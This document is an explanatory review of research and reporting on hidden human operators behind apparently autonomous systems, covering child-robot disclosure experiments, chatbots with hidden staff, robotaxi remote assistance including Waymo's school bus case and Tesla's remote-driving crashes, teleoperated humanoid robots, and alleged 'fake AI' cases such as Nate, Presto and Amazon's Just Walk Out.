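*The wizard and I* (2022) reports an experiment in which 168 children aged 7 to 10 each met the small humanoid robot Nao once, while a person operated it either openly or covertly. Children who knew about the operator considered the robot less autonomous and less humanlike, but there was no effect on how much they trusted it, how close they felt to it, or how alive and socially present it seemed. If the two groups were about equal in size, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have detected a large loss of trust.

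By contrast, children who were told what a robot lacks trusted it less than other children did, although they felt just as close to it. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) studied 144 children aged 8 and 9, who each spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot that played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. Half of the children heard remarks unrelated to robots, and the other half heard that the robot lacked intelligence, self-consciousness, emotions and other human capacities. After the story, for example, the experimenter told the first group that fairytales often feature dragons and witches, and told the second that the story had been in the robot's computer all along.

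So telling people who was acting did not change their trust, but telling them what the machine could not do reduced it. This would fit with trust depending more on beliefs about the robot's abilities than on beliefs about who controls it. But these results come from separate experiments, and 14 reminders in 12 minutes is far more than most users would get. Van Straten and colleagues also define trust as a belief in another's benevolence and honesty. A child can think a robot means well and still doubt its arithmetic, so these scores may not predict whether the child would accept a wrong answer from it.

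In *Wizard of Oz vs autonomous* (Tozadore, Pinto and colleagues, 2017), 82 children aged 7 to 11 met a Nao robot that was either autonomous or teleoperated. The two groups enjoyed it about equally. According to Nasir and colleagues, the researchers revealed the operator at the end and had the teleoperated group fill in the questionnaire again. Tozadore and colleagues found that these children now rated the robot as less intelligent. The children had seen no new behaviour, so the news must have caused the change, but they may not have changed their minds. A child who is asked the same questions again just after a surprising announcement may guess that the adults want different answers.

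Age also matters. In *You made him be alive*, Cameron, Fernando and colleagues (2017) showed 72 children a robot called Zeno, which either stayed still or made happy and sad faces. An experimenter triggered the faces by pressing a button on the robot's chest or, in another group, secretly from a laptop. The children rated Zeno on a scale from machine (negative scores) to person (positive scores). Those aged six and under averaged −0.70 if they saw the button pressed and 0.24 if they did not. For older children, the difference was not significant (−0.43 and −0.17).

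The younger children's scores were highest, averaging 0.88, when Zeno did nothing. Seeing an adult work the controls therefore made the robot seem more like a machine to them, rather than apparent autonomy making it seem more like a person. Each combination of age and condition had only about a dozen children, so the study could have missed a smaller effect at older ages. *The wizard and I*, which used a larger sample and a different measure, did find that children aged 7 to 10 saw an openly operated robot as less humanlike.

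### Customers who learn that a person is helping

Most research on customer-service chat looks at the opposite disclosure, telling customers that they are talking to software. *Trust me, I'm a bot* found that when the service was very important to customers, disclosure reduced their trust and so made them less likely to stay with the company. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made them more likely to stay, perhaps because they expected less of a machine.

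In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) tested the disclosure of hidden human operation to customers of a telecommunications company. The company's chat service introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". The software matched each message to a list of customer intentions, such as cancelling a contract. If its confidence was above 0.95, it sent a prewritten answer. Otherwise, an employee confirmed or edited the software's suggestion or wrote a new reply. Employees stepped in during 60.8% of chats, and the company had not told customers about them before the experiment.

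For two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four versions of the service. In one, the welcome message added that a human colleague would answer if the chatbot could not. In another, customers got a message when an employee took over. The third version included both messages, and the fourth included neither.

| What customers learned | Customers | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat | Employee minutes per chat |
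|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about employees | 2,179 | 7.12 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| At the start, that one might answer | 2,326 | 8.75 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| During the chat, when one took over | 2,110 | 7.21 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| Both | 2,351 | 8.90 | 1.26 | 1.05 |

The messages clearly affected whether people believed a human was involved. In a separate check, 120 people watched recordings of a chat and rated how strongly they believed this, from 1 to 7. The average was 1.46 without disclosure, 3.76 with the welcome message and 6.17 with the message at the takeover. Nasir's robot, by contrast, largely failed to convince people that it had an operator. A notice at the moment of takeover may work better because it refers to a particular reply, while a general announcement leaves people to work out what the operator is doing.

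Gnewuch and colleagues found that customers who knew about the employees wrote longer and more natural sentences. A follow-up online experiment found that people did this because they wanted to make a good impression. The software handled these sentences less well and passed more of them to employees. The change in writing probably doesn't fully explain the additional employee replies, since customers who learned of an employee only at the takeover wrote messages of almost the usual length and still received over a third more employee replies. Chats with either disclosure lasted about a minute longer, so customers may also have kept talking because someone was there.

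The researchers estimate that the extra work raised the cost of human involvement by 38% to 70%, but customers' problems were solved to about the same extent in all four groups. Customers asked for an employee outright in only 3.3% of chats, but those who read the disclosure at the start were more likely to do so. Their messages were also slightly more negative in tone. None of this directly measures trust, but asking for a person is a way of relying less on the software.

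The experiment also shows a problem with judging a machine by its intervention rate. The chatbot was identical in all four groups, yet employees sent 70% more replies per chat when customers received both disclosures than when they received neither. A company that kept its staff hidden would therefore measure a lower rate, and its software would seem more autonomous than if customers knew about the staff. Current language models handle long, natural sentences much better than a 2019 chatbot, so wordier customers would probably make less difference today, though customers might still ask for a person.

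### Playing against a supposed bot

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. The partner was either a person or a learning algorithm called S++, and the researchers also varied whether people thought they were playing with a person or a machine.

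| Partner | Participants who heard "human" | Participants who heard "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 | 180 |
| Algorithm | 160 | 188 |

The 180 people who played a game with a human they thought was a bot were in the same position as users of a service in which a person secretly does the software's job.

Participants cooperated slightly more with the algorithm (46% of the time) than with other people (41%), mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game. They cooperated less if they thought their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. Disclosing that the algorithm was a bot reduced cooperation with it by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel its advantage over human partners. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this advice had no noticeable effect.

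Lower cooperation could mean that people did not trust a bot to cooperate, or that they did not mind taking advantage of one. In the first round, before anyone had seen their partner move, people's cooperation with supposed bots and supposed humans did not differ significantly. The difference became significant in rounds two and three, even after the researchers controlled for the partner's earlier moves. If people had distrusted bots from the start, the difference should have appeared in the first round. They seem instead to have responded less generously to the same moves when they attributed them to a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also cite research showing that people break promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person, which fits a lack of concern at least as well as a lack of trust.

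These early rounds also best isolate the effect of the belief, because the partner's behaviour soon changed. S++ lowered its expectations when people defected, and lowered them further when people knew that it was a bot. Lower expectations made it less likely to seek mutual cooperation. A difference in round 40 therefore reflects both the belief and 39 rounds of different treatment. Gnewuch's study has the same problem, because customers' wording changed how much the chatbot could do. In any long interaction, researchers can hold the machine's design constant, but its behaviour will depend partly on how people treat it.

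### Following a robot through smoke

Overtrust matters most when acting on it could get someone hurt. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead people to a room, navigating badly for half of them. The researchers then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm, and the robot pointed to an exit. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

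A hidden researcher controlled the robot, so the participants were unknowingly following a person's directions. Because no group knew about the operator, the experiment cannot show whether belief in the robot's autonomy affected the result. People might have followed the robot because it looked official, because they had little time to think, or because they assumed that someone responsible had put it there. Some may have suspected that the smoke was part of the experiment.

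It is unclear how disclosure would have changed the outcome. People who knew that a person was steering the robot might have followed it just as readily, assuming that the operator could see where the fire was, or they might have ignored it because they had watched the operator get lost a few minutes earlier. The experiment does show that people may keep following a guide that has just performed badly. That is a mistake about what the guide can do, and people could make it whoever they thought was in control.

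### Beliefs, liking and reliance

Learning that a machine has a human operator can change what people believe about it without making them like it less. Audiences enjoy puppets even when they can see the puppeteer, and the children in *The wizard and I* seem to have reacted similarly. A company or research team should therefore not use continued affection for a robot to judge whether users have understood the disclosure or what the robot can do.

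There is much less evidence about reliance. Nasir and colleagues report that people's willingness to follow the robot's advice in the Connect 4 game differed significantly depending on what it had told them about its operator. Only 29 people took part, however, and the result was borderline. The chat experiments are much larger, but they measured requests for an employee and cooperation in a game, which are different from following advice that might be wrong.

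People can also have good reason to change their beliefs about a machine without changing how much they rely on it. Suppose a passenger learns that a remote operator helps a driverless taxi through difficult junctions. The passenger should think less of the car's own abilities, but can sensibly keep taking the taxi as long as the operator is on duty. A passenger who rates their trust in the service at four out of five both before and after learning this may have understood the news perfectly, though it would be a mistake to leave a rating of the car alone unchanged. A useful questionnaire would ask both how far people trust the service as it runs today and how far they would trust the car without the operator.

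## How do robotaxis and humanoid robots rely on remote operators?

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, get help from remote staff whom passengers never see. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run driverless vehicles, asking what their remote staff do and how often they step in. Most described remote assistance, in which staff advise the vehicle but do not drive it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared Aurora's remote staff to dispatchers. They might advise a driverless truck about an unusual road closure, but they cannot steer or brake it. Tesla was the exception, because its operators can also drive the car.

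### One request from start to finish

Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, described the process in its letter to Markey:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and its driving system sends a request for help. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on alone.
2. Software passes the request to a free operator, whom Waymo calls an agent, with training for that type of task. Agents do not watch particular cars.
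3. The agent answers. Some tasks are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. In the meantime the driving system stays in control and keeps working on the problem. Waymo said that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.
5. If an answer does arrive, the driving system can use it, delay it or reject it. In a video that Waymo published in 2024, a car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.
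6. The agent goes back into the pool and may next help a car in another city.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency, or transmission delay, of about 150 milliseconds for remote agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. If both directions are equally fast, working from abroad adds about a fifth of a second to the round trip. That hardly matters when an exchange between car and agent takes several seconds, especially since the car brakes and swerves by itself in an emergency. But half of all transmissions are slower than the median, and Waymo gave no worst-case figure, although Markey had asked for one.

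Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time. Roughly half of its agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. A senior team, all in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car struck a pupil in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A bystander could easily have thought that the car had found its own way there.

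### A wrong answer about a school bus

Waymo says its remote agents advise the car but do not control it, because the driving system can always reject their advice. Safety researcher Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues instead that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that the important question is whether the car and its assistant are safe enough together.

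A case in Austin, Texas, shows how much an agent's advice can matter. The preliminary facts come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026, investigation HWY26FH007). Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, but there was no crash.

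The car behaved correctly until it received the answer. Its ability to reject advice did not help, probably because it had asked a factual question. The car can use its own sensors to check whether a path suggested by an agent is clear, but it can check a factual answer only by settling the question it needed help with. It could have been designed to keep waiting whenever its own evidence for a school bus was strong, but then it might stay stuck behind an ordinary parked bus even after a correct "No".

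"Advice" accurately describes how the system works, but it understates the agent's influence in this case. A single word from the agent set the car moving, even though the agent never steered it.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, uses the case to question the companies' assurances that their cars ignore bad advice. That criticism is fair. The report also raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither explanation looks likely, because only overseas agents lack US licences and this one was in Michigan, and a bus takes much longer to load than a video signal takes to arrive. The NTSB has not yet explained the wrong answer.

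Earlier incidents had led Waymo to announce a recall of 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software. Federal investigators later began investigating another Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on March 25, as Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. An onlooker at any of these stops would naturally blame the software and, in the January 12 case, overlook the person who gave the wrong answer.

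### Seven companies withhold their intervention rates

Senator Markey asked each of the seven companies how often its vehicles got remote help and how often that help changed what the vehicle did. All seven refused to give figures. They were more open about what their operators are allowed to do and where those operators work, and some gave latency figures when his office followed up.

| Company | What operators may do | Where they work | One-way latency |
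|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | 100–140 ms, up to 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge the car, or drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not given |
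| Waymo | Advise | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | Advise | United States | Up to 333 ms |

The companies gave different reasons for withholding the rates. Waymo called them trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. Nuro cited confidentiality, security and privacy. May Mobility said the numbers could be misleading because companies have no standard way of counting interventions.

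May Mobility has a point, since a company could count every request, only the requests that a person answers, or only the answers that change the car's plan. By Waymo's account, the first number would be several times the second. But a company could publish all three with definitions, and Markey had already asked separately about help that changed the driving plan. Commercial secrecy better explains the refusals, though it leaves the public unable to check Waymo's statement that requests per mile have fallen substantially.

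Motional's letter gives a rare figure on why its vehicles needed remote help. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. These percentages suggest that the software got much better at this task, but they don't show how the overall intervention rate changed. If the number of other interactions per mile had stayed the same, total interactions per mile would have fallen by almost 90%. If other interactions had increased many times over, the total could have stayed level or even risen.

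Aurora has discussed remote assistance publicly since 2019, and Waymo published a description of it in 2024, but Markey's office still considers it largely unknown to the public. A passenger who has read Waymo's blog may know that remote agents exist but cannot find out whether one helps on every ride or on one ride in a hundred. Futurism reports that, with so little information available, conspiracy theories spread online claiming Waymo's cars were not autonomous at all.

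### What 70 agents could do

Waymo's staffing figures are enough to rule out the most extreme of these theories. In February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time, 3,000 cars, and over 400,000 rides and four million miles a week. Seventy people around the clock supply

70 × 60 × 24 × 7 = 705,600 minutes a week.

Divided by 400,000 rides, that is at most about 1.8 staffed minutes per ride. There was one agent for every 43 cars.

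The agents therefore could not have been driving the whole fleet. If the cars averaged 10 to 30 mph, they took about 133,000 to 400,000 hours to drive four million miles. The agents worked 11,760 hours. Even if they had spent every minute on moving cars, each handling one car at a time, they could have attended to only 3% to 9% of the driving. The true share must have been lower, since agents also wait for requests, check cabins and talk to the police.

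This calculation gives an upper limit on human attention, but the same staffing figures are consistent with very different numbers of requests. If agents are busy half of the time and each request takes ten seconds, they would handle about 2.1 million requests a week, or five per ride. If they are busy a tenth of the time and each request takes a minute, they would handle about 70,000 a week, or one for every six rides. Neither estimate includes requests that the car resolves before an agent answers.

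The average doesn't show when agents matter most, either. The agent in the school bus case probably spent only a few seconds on it, out of all the hours Waymo's agents work in a week. Requests can also come all at once, as they did when a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025.

Waymo has grown since February, to roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, and reportedly aimed for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone, it provided about 357,000 rides a week in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At February's ratio of agents to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 467 agents on duty. If Waymo can run that fleet with far fewer, and the agents' work stays the same, that will be good evidence that each car needs less help.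 Waymo has a strong financial reason to reduce the number of agents per car.

### When the operator drives

Tesla said in its letter that its operators can give advice and, as a last resort, may take direct control of a car. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph when they take over, and software then limits it to 10 mph. They can also talk to passengers, unlock doors and nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards.

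Waymo has a tool that comes close to this. It lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

Tesla has reported three crashes with a remote operator driving, which Electrek describes in *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026):

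- In July 2025 a car in Austin would not move forward. An operator took over, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026 an operator drove another car in Austin into a construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026 an operator was helping a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla reported minor damage and no injuries.

In the first two crashes, a safety monitor (an employee who rides along to step in if needed) was behind the wheel and no passengers were on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The public learned of the remote operators' role only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its crash reports.

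Tesla has not disclosed how many times its operators have driven cars remotely, so the rate at which remote driving leads to crashes is unknown. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but companies do not file crash reports about interventions that go well. The three crashes do show that taking over from the car can add risks. *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 10 mph covers about 1.3 metres, can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose operators routinely have authority to drive, and it gave no latency figure.

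In these crashes, hidden operation could make the car look less capable than it is, since a witness who saw an apparently driverless car hit a fence would probably blame the software for a remote operator's driving. The software had also fallen short, though, because it had got stuck and needed help.

Tesla's letter described its Austin service as "fully autonomous" since June 2025, although employees were riding in the cars. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that the fleet appeared to be running without them by August 2026. Tesla has since put the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, into service and announced a million miles of unsupervised driving, which TechRadar covered in *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. "Unsupervised" here means that no employee is in the car. Removing that employee is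 real progress, but passengers lose the only helper they could see, and remote operators become the only staff who can step in quickly.

### Humanoid robots at public events

Tesla also uses remote operators with Optimus, its humanoid robot. At a company event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks, chatted with guests and played rock-paper-scissors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the audience the robots would walk among them, but did not mention operators while he was on stage. Bloomberg later reported that the robots walked by themselves, but that employees elsewhere controlled many of their interactions with guests.

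Some guests found out about the human assistance by asking the robots. In one widely shared video, a robot serving drinks told a guest that a human was assisting it that day. In another, the voice coming from a robot was evasive about how much of it was AI. What guests learned therefore depended on which robot they met and what they asked it. People who watched only the official broadcast had less information, and because the robots' walking was real, their conversation seemed more autonomous too.

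At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Many viewers concluded that its operator had just taken off a virtual-reality headset. This is a good guess, because a person would make that gesture to remove a headset, but it has no obvious use for a robot.

### A remote operator in the home

1X, which makes humanoid robots for homes, has been much more open about its operators. It began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned the first US deliveries for 2026. The company told buyers that NEO would do some chores by itself. If NEO did not know a chore, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee would guide the robot remotely, and the robot would learn from the recordings.

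Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch, and a person operated it for every chore she saw. NEO took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Bernt Børnich, chief executive of 1X, told her that in 2026 NEO would do most household tasks autonomously, though with varying quality. A buyer who read the whole announcement would have known that operators were involved but, much like a Waymo passenger, would have had to guess how often they would be needed.

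The operator sees the home through the robot's cameras, including any family members, visitors, medicines or letters in view. 1X said that an operator could not connect without the owner's permission, that owners could put rooms off limits, and that software could blur people in the video. It also said that lights on the robot's head would change colour while an operator was in control.

These measures mostly protect the robot's owner. A visitor or a cleaner has not agreed to anything and may not know what the lights mean, so the operator is hidden from them. Young children may not understand the arrangement even if someone explains it. The owner's permission also covers a whole session, during which the robot may turn its head towards something the owner had not thought about.

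Robotaxi companies can avoid some of these privacy problems because their operators mostly need to see the road. Motional, for example, gives its operators no access to cameras or microphones inside the cabin. But an operator guiding a robot through someone's laundry has to see that person's belongings. Blurring faces helps, but the operator still needs to see what is on the floor to pick it up safely.

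In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that workers who labelled images to train Roomba robot vacuum software had posted pictures taken by test versions of the vacuum, including one of a woman on a toilet, in private social media groups. These workers did not operate the robots, but like remote operators, they could see inside strangers' homes. The testers had agreed to share data with the manufacturer, but probably did not expect the pictures to be posted on social media.

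### Labelled videos and false suspicions

Most people see humanoid robots in videos, where a small caption may be the only indication of who is controlling the robot. In January 2024, Musk posted a clip of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's. Musk added in a follow-up post that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously, but people who saw only the clip missed the correction.

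Some developers say in the video itself whether a robot is teleoperated. In early 2024, 1X released a video of its earlier robots tidying up and stated that it involved no teleoperation, scripted movements, cuts or speeding up. The same winter, a Stanford team published clips of Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two arms, doing housework. The researchers said which clips showed teleoperation, but many people online still thought the robot was acting autonomously in them. One of the researchers then posted clips of the robot failing when it worked by itself, including dropping glasses and spilling food.

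That collection corrected an impression that a label cannot, because the word "autonomous" on a clip doesn't show how many attempts failed beforehand or whether the robot could do the same job in a different kitchen. A clip truthfully labelled "teleoperated" shows only that the robot's arms and hands can physically do the task. A success rate over many attempts in unfamiliar rooms would be much more useful.

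Viewers sometimes wrongly suspect that a robot has a person inside. In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented IRON, a humanoid robot with a soft covering. Its smooth, swaying walk looked so natural that many people online insisted there was a human inside. They had some reason for suspicion, because in 2018 Russian state television had shown a "robot" that turned out to be a man in a costume. XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, brought IRON back on stage, where staff cut open the covering of one leg to expose the machinery, and the robot walked again.

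The demonstration settled whether someone was inside the robot, but it could not show whether someone was steering it from another room or whether it was playing back a walk that engineers had prepared, because the leg would look the same in either case.

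## How have software agents and AI services relied on unseen workers?

Users of a shopping app see only the result of their request, and a worker in a call centre can often produce the same result as a program. The best evidence of who did the work comes from companies' internal records, which have mostly become public through prosecutors, regulators and journalists.

### Nate's shopping app

Nate, a New York start-up, offered an app for buying things from any online shop with a single tap. When a user tapped "buy" on a pair of trainers, the app was supposed to choose the size, fill in the address and payment details, and place the order. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did all of this. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, sued him.

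In February 2020, an investor's employee asked how often "a human needs to get involved", according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025). Saniger answered that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that Nate's customers used most. An investor would have concluded that people handled fewer than one order in ten. The SEC alleges that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, were placing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021, the month Nate finished raising another $34 million, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

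The employee who asked the question had also tried the app, and the purchase went through. According to the SEC, Nate's engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases succeeded. Saniger also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly. A successful test therefore did not show that software could make the purchase, or that ordinary customers would get the same service.

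Most of Nate's staff did not know either. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told people that the data was a trade secret. Waymo gives the same reason for withholding its intervention rates, but its staffing figures rule out people driving the whole fleet. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that cites trade secrecy runs a mostly automated system or relies on people to do most of the work.

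Nate's software had difficulty finding the right buttons on each shop's page without the site blocking it, according to Gizmodo, which quotes a 2022 report by the technology news site The Information. In the autumn of 2021, Nate began using "bots", simpler programs that could complete purchases on websites they had been set up for. Saniger had dismissed bots in his pitch to investors because they crash whenever a shop adds a product or changes its design. By then, users who believed that no person had touched their order were sometimes right, but investors who believed that the software could handle every shop were still wrong.

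Nate failed to raise more money after The Information's report and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) described both cases as still in their early stages, with a conference in the criminal case set for November 5. The claims therefore remain allegations, though they rest partly on dated messages, which are harder to dispute than people's memories. The SEC's complaint is inconsistent about how many orders people processed, describing the share as all, virtually all or most.

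### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold a system called Presto Voice, which took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. Between October 2022 and May 2023, the company filed five documents with the SEC stating that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) explains how the original version of Presto's own technology handled an order:

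1. Speech recognition software turned the customer's words into text.
2. The text appeared on the screen of a worker in the Philippines, India or elsewhere.
3. The worker entered the order into the restaurant's system.
4. Software turned the confirmation into speech and played it to the customer.

The customer spoke to a machine and heard a machine reply, but for every order a person made the decision in between. In June 2023, Presto began testing a newer version that could complete some orders without human help.

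Presto told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The company counted only interventions by restaurant staff and left out those by workers overseas.

| Who steps in | Which system | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant staff | Presto Voice, as Presto described it to investors in January 2023 | Under 5% |
| Restaurant staff | Presto's own technology, average across restaurants in December 2023 | 15% |
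| Off-site workers | Newer version, June to December 2023 | About 70% |
| Off-site workers | Original version, from September 2022 | 100% |

A restaurant manager might reasonably care most about the 15%, since that is how often an employee has to leave the grill, but an investor who wanted to know what the software could do needed the 70% and the 100%. Presto's executives knew that the wording was a problem. One warned colleagues in January 2023 that the company was reporting 95% accuracy without saying that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Software was transcribing the customers' speech, so the warning slightly overstated the point, but it was much closer to the truth than what investors had heard.

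The units used by Presto's largest customer ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. The SEC found that Presto knew the system had some human support, but not in detail how much it needed. Presto had repeated Hi Auto's performance figures without checking them. A company can therefore mislead others about hidden workers partly because it knows too little about them itself.

Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the rules again but imposed no fine, after considering its poor finances and cooperation. The evidence is still stronger than in Nate's case, because Presto published the 70% and 100% figures in its own filings in late 2023, after it learned of the investigation. Presto sold its assets in December 2024 to a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital. The business still sells Presto Voice under the name Presto Phoenix,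 according to *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025).

### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to work out what each shopper takes, so shoppers can leave without going through a checkout. In The Information's *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled*, Theo Wayt reported that the team behind it had struggled to control costs. Retail Insight Network quotes his figure of about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales for mid-May 2022, compared with an internal target of 20 to 50. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, more than 1,000 remote employees labelled video for training and reviewed cases where the system had failed.

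Many people took this to mean that workers in India were watching shoppers live and ringing up their groceries. Amazon (2024) denied reports that the system relied on remote reviewers. It said its employees label data to improve the software and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts".

Other statements from the company were less absolute. A spokesman said that employees looked into "a small minority" of visits when the system could not work out what a shopper had taken, Entrepreneur reported. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, said in an interview, *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024), that 700 in 1,000 "sounds high". He said that Amazon had labelled a large share of early purchases in its bigger stores to train the software, but not while it was producing the receipts. He also said that people reviewed a very small percentage of videos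 as part of the receipt process, but declined to give the figure.

An employee who watches a recording to decide what goes on a shopper's receipt is a hidden operator, even if the shopper has already left. Labeling the same recording a week later does not count as hidden operation, because it does not change the bill. Amazon's denial of live viewing does not rule out either kind of work. The company and its critics agree that people decided what some shoppers were charged for, but disagree about how many purchases this involved.

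The figure of 700 does not show what share of receipts people decided, because it counts reviews, and one purchase may have had several. If Kumar is right, it also combines training work with decisions about receipts. Amazon has the data to separate the two, but it also has a clear interest in reporting a low number. On the public evidence, people might have decided 2% of receipts in 2022 or a much larger share.

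In April 2024, Amazon announced that it was removing Just Walk Out from 30 US grocery stores. It said that people doing a large weekly shop wanted to see a running total, which its computerised shopping carts could show. In January 2026 it announced the closure of its Go and Fresh stores, but Amazon says that Just Walk Out now operates in more than 360 locations run by other companies, up from about 140 in 2024. That expansion would be expensive if people still had to review most purchases, so the share they review has probably fallen. Many of these locations are small shops in places such as stadiums and airports, where people buy only a few things, which may also make purchases easier for the software to track.

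### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company once valued at $1.5 billion, sold an app-building service with an AI assistant called Natasha. After the company collapsed in 2025, many news outlets reported that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be the AI.

Orosz (2025), in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, spoke to several former Builder.ai engineers and concluded that the company had not passed off the work of 700 engineers as AI. The company had built a code generator on top of Claude and other language models, according to a passage quoted in *Debunking the Myth*. Orosz also argues that having hundreds of developers simulate an AI would have made little sense in 2024, when language models could already write code. The engineers' account is better evidence than the headlines because they knew the system first-hand, but they also had reason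 to defend their own work.

Even with a real code generator, engineers could have written or repaired much of what customers received. This is an ordinary way to run a software company, and it becomes hidden human operation only if customers believe that the AI did the work alone. It is unclear how much of a typical finished app came from Natasha.

The financial allegations are separate. An audit found that Builder.ai had claimed $220 million in sales when it had made only $50 million, according to iHeart's *AI Company Turns Out To Be 700 Engineers And Not AI* (2025). This short radio item also repeats the disputed story, so its exact figures may be unreliable. Overstating sales more than fourfold would badly mislead investors even if Natasha had written all the code. People who heard about both scandals could easily have taken proof of one as proof of the other.

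### Agents and their owners on Moltbook

On Moltbook, the hidden operators were users rather than employees. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the site in January 2026 as a forum where AI agents could post and people could only watch. Agents seemed to found a religion and complain about their owners, and screenshots of their posts spread widely. The security company Wiz then found that the site had no way of checking whether an AI or a person using a script had written a post. An exposed database listed about 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 human owners.

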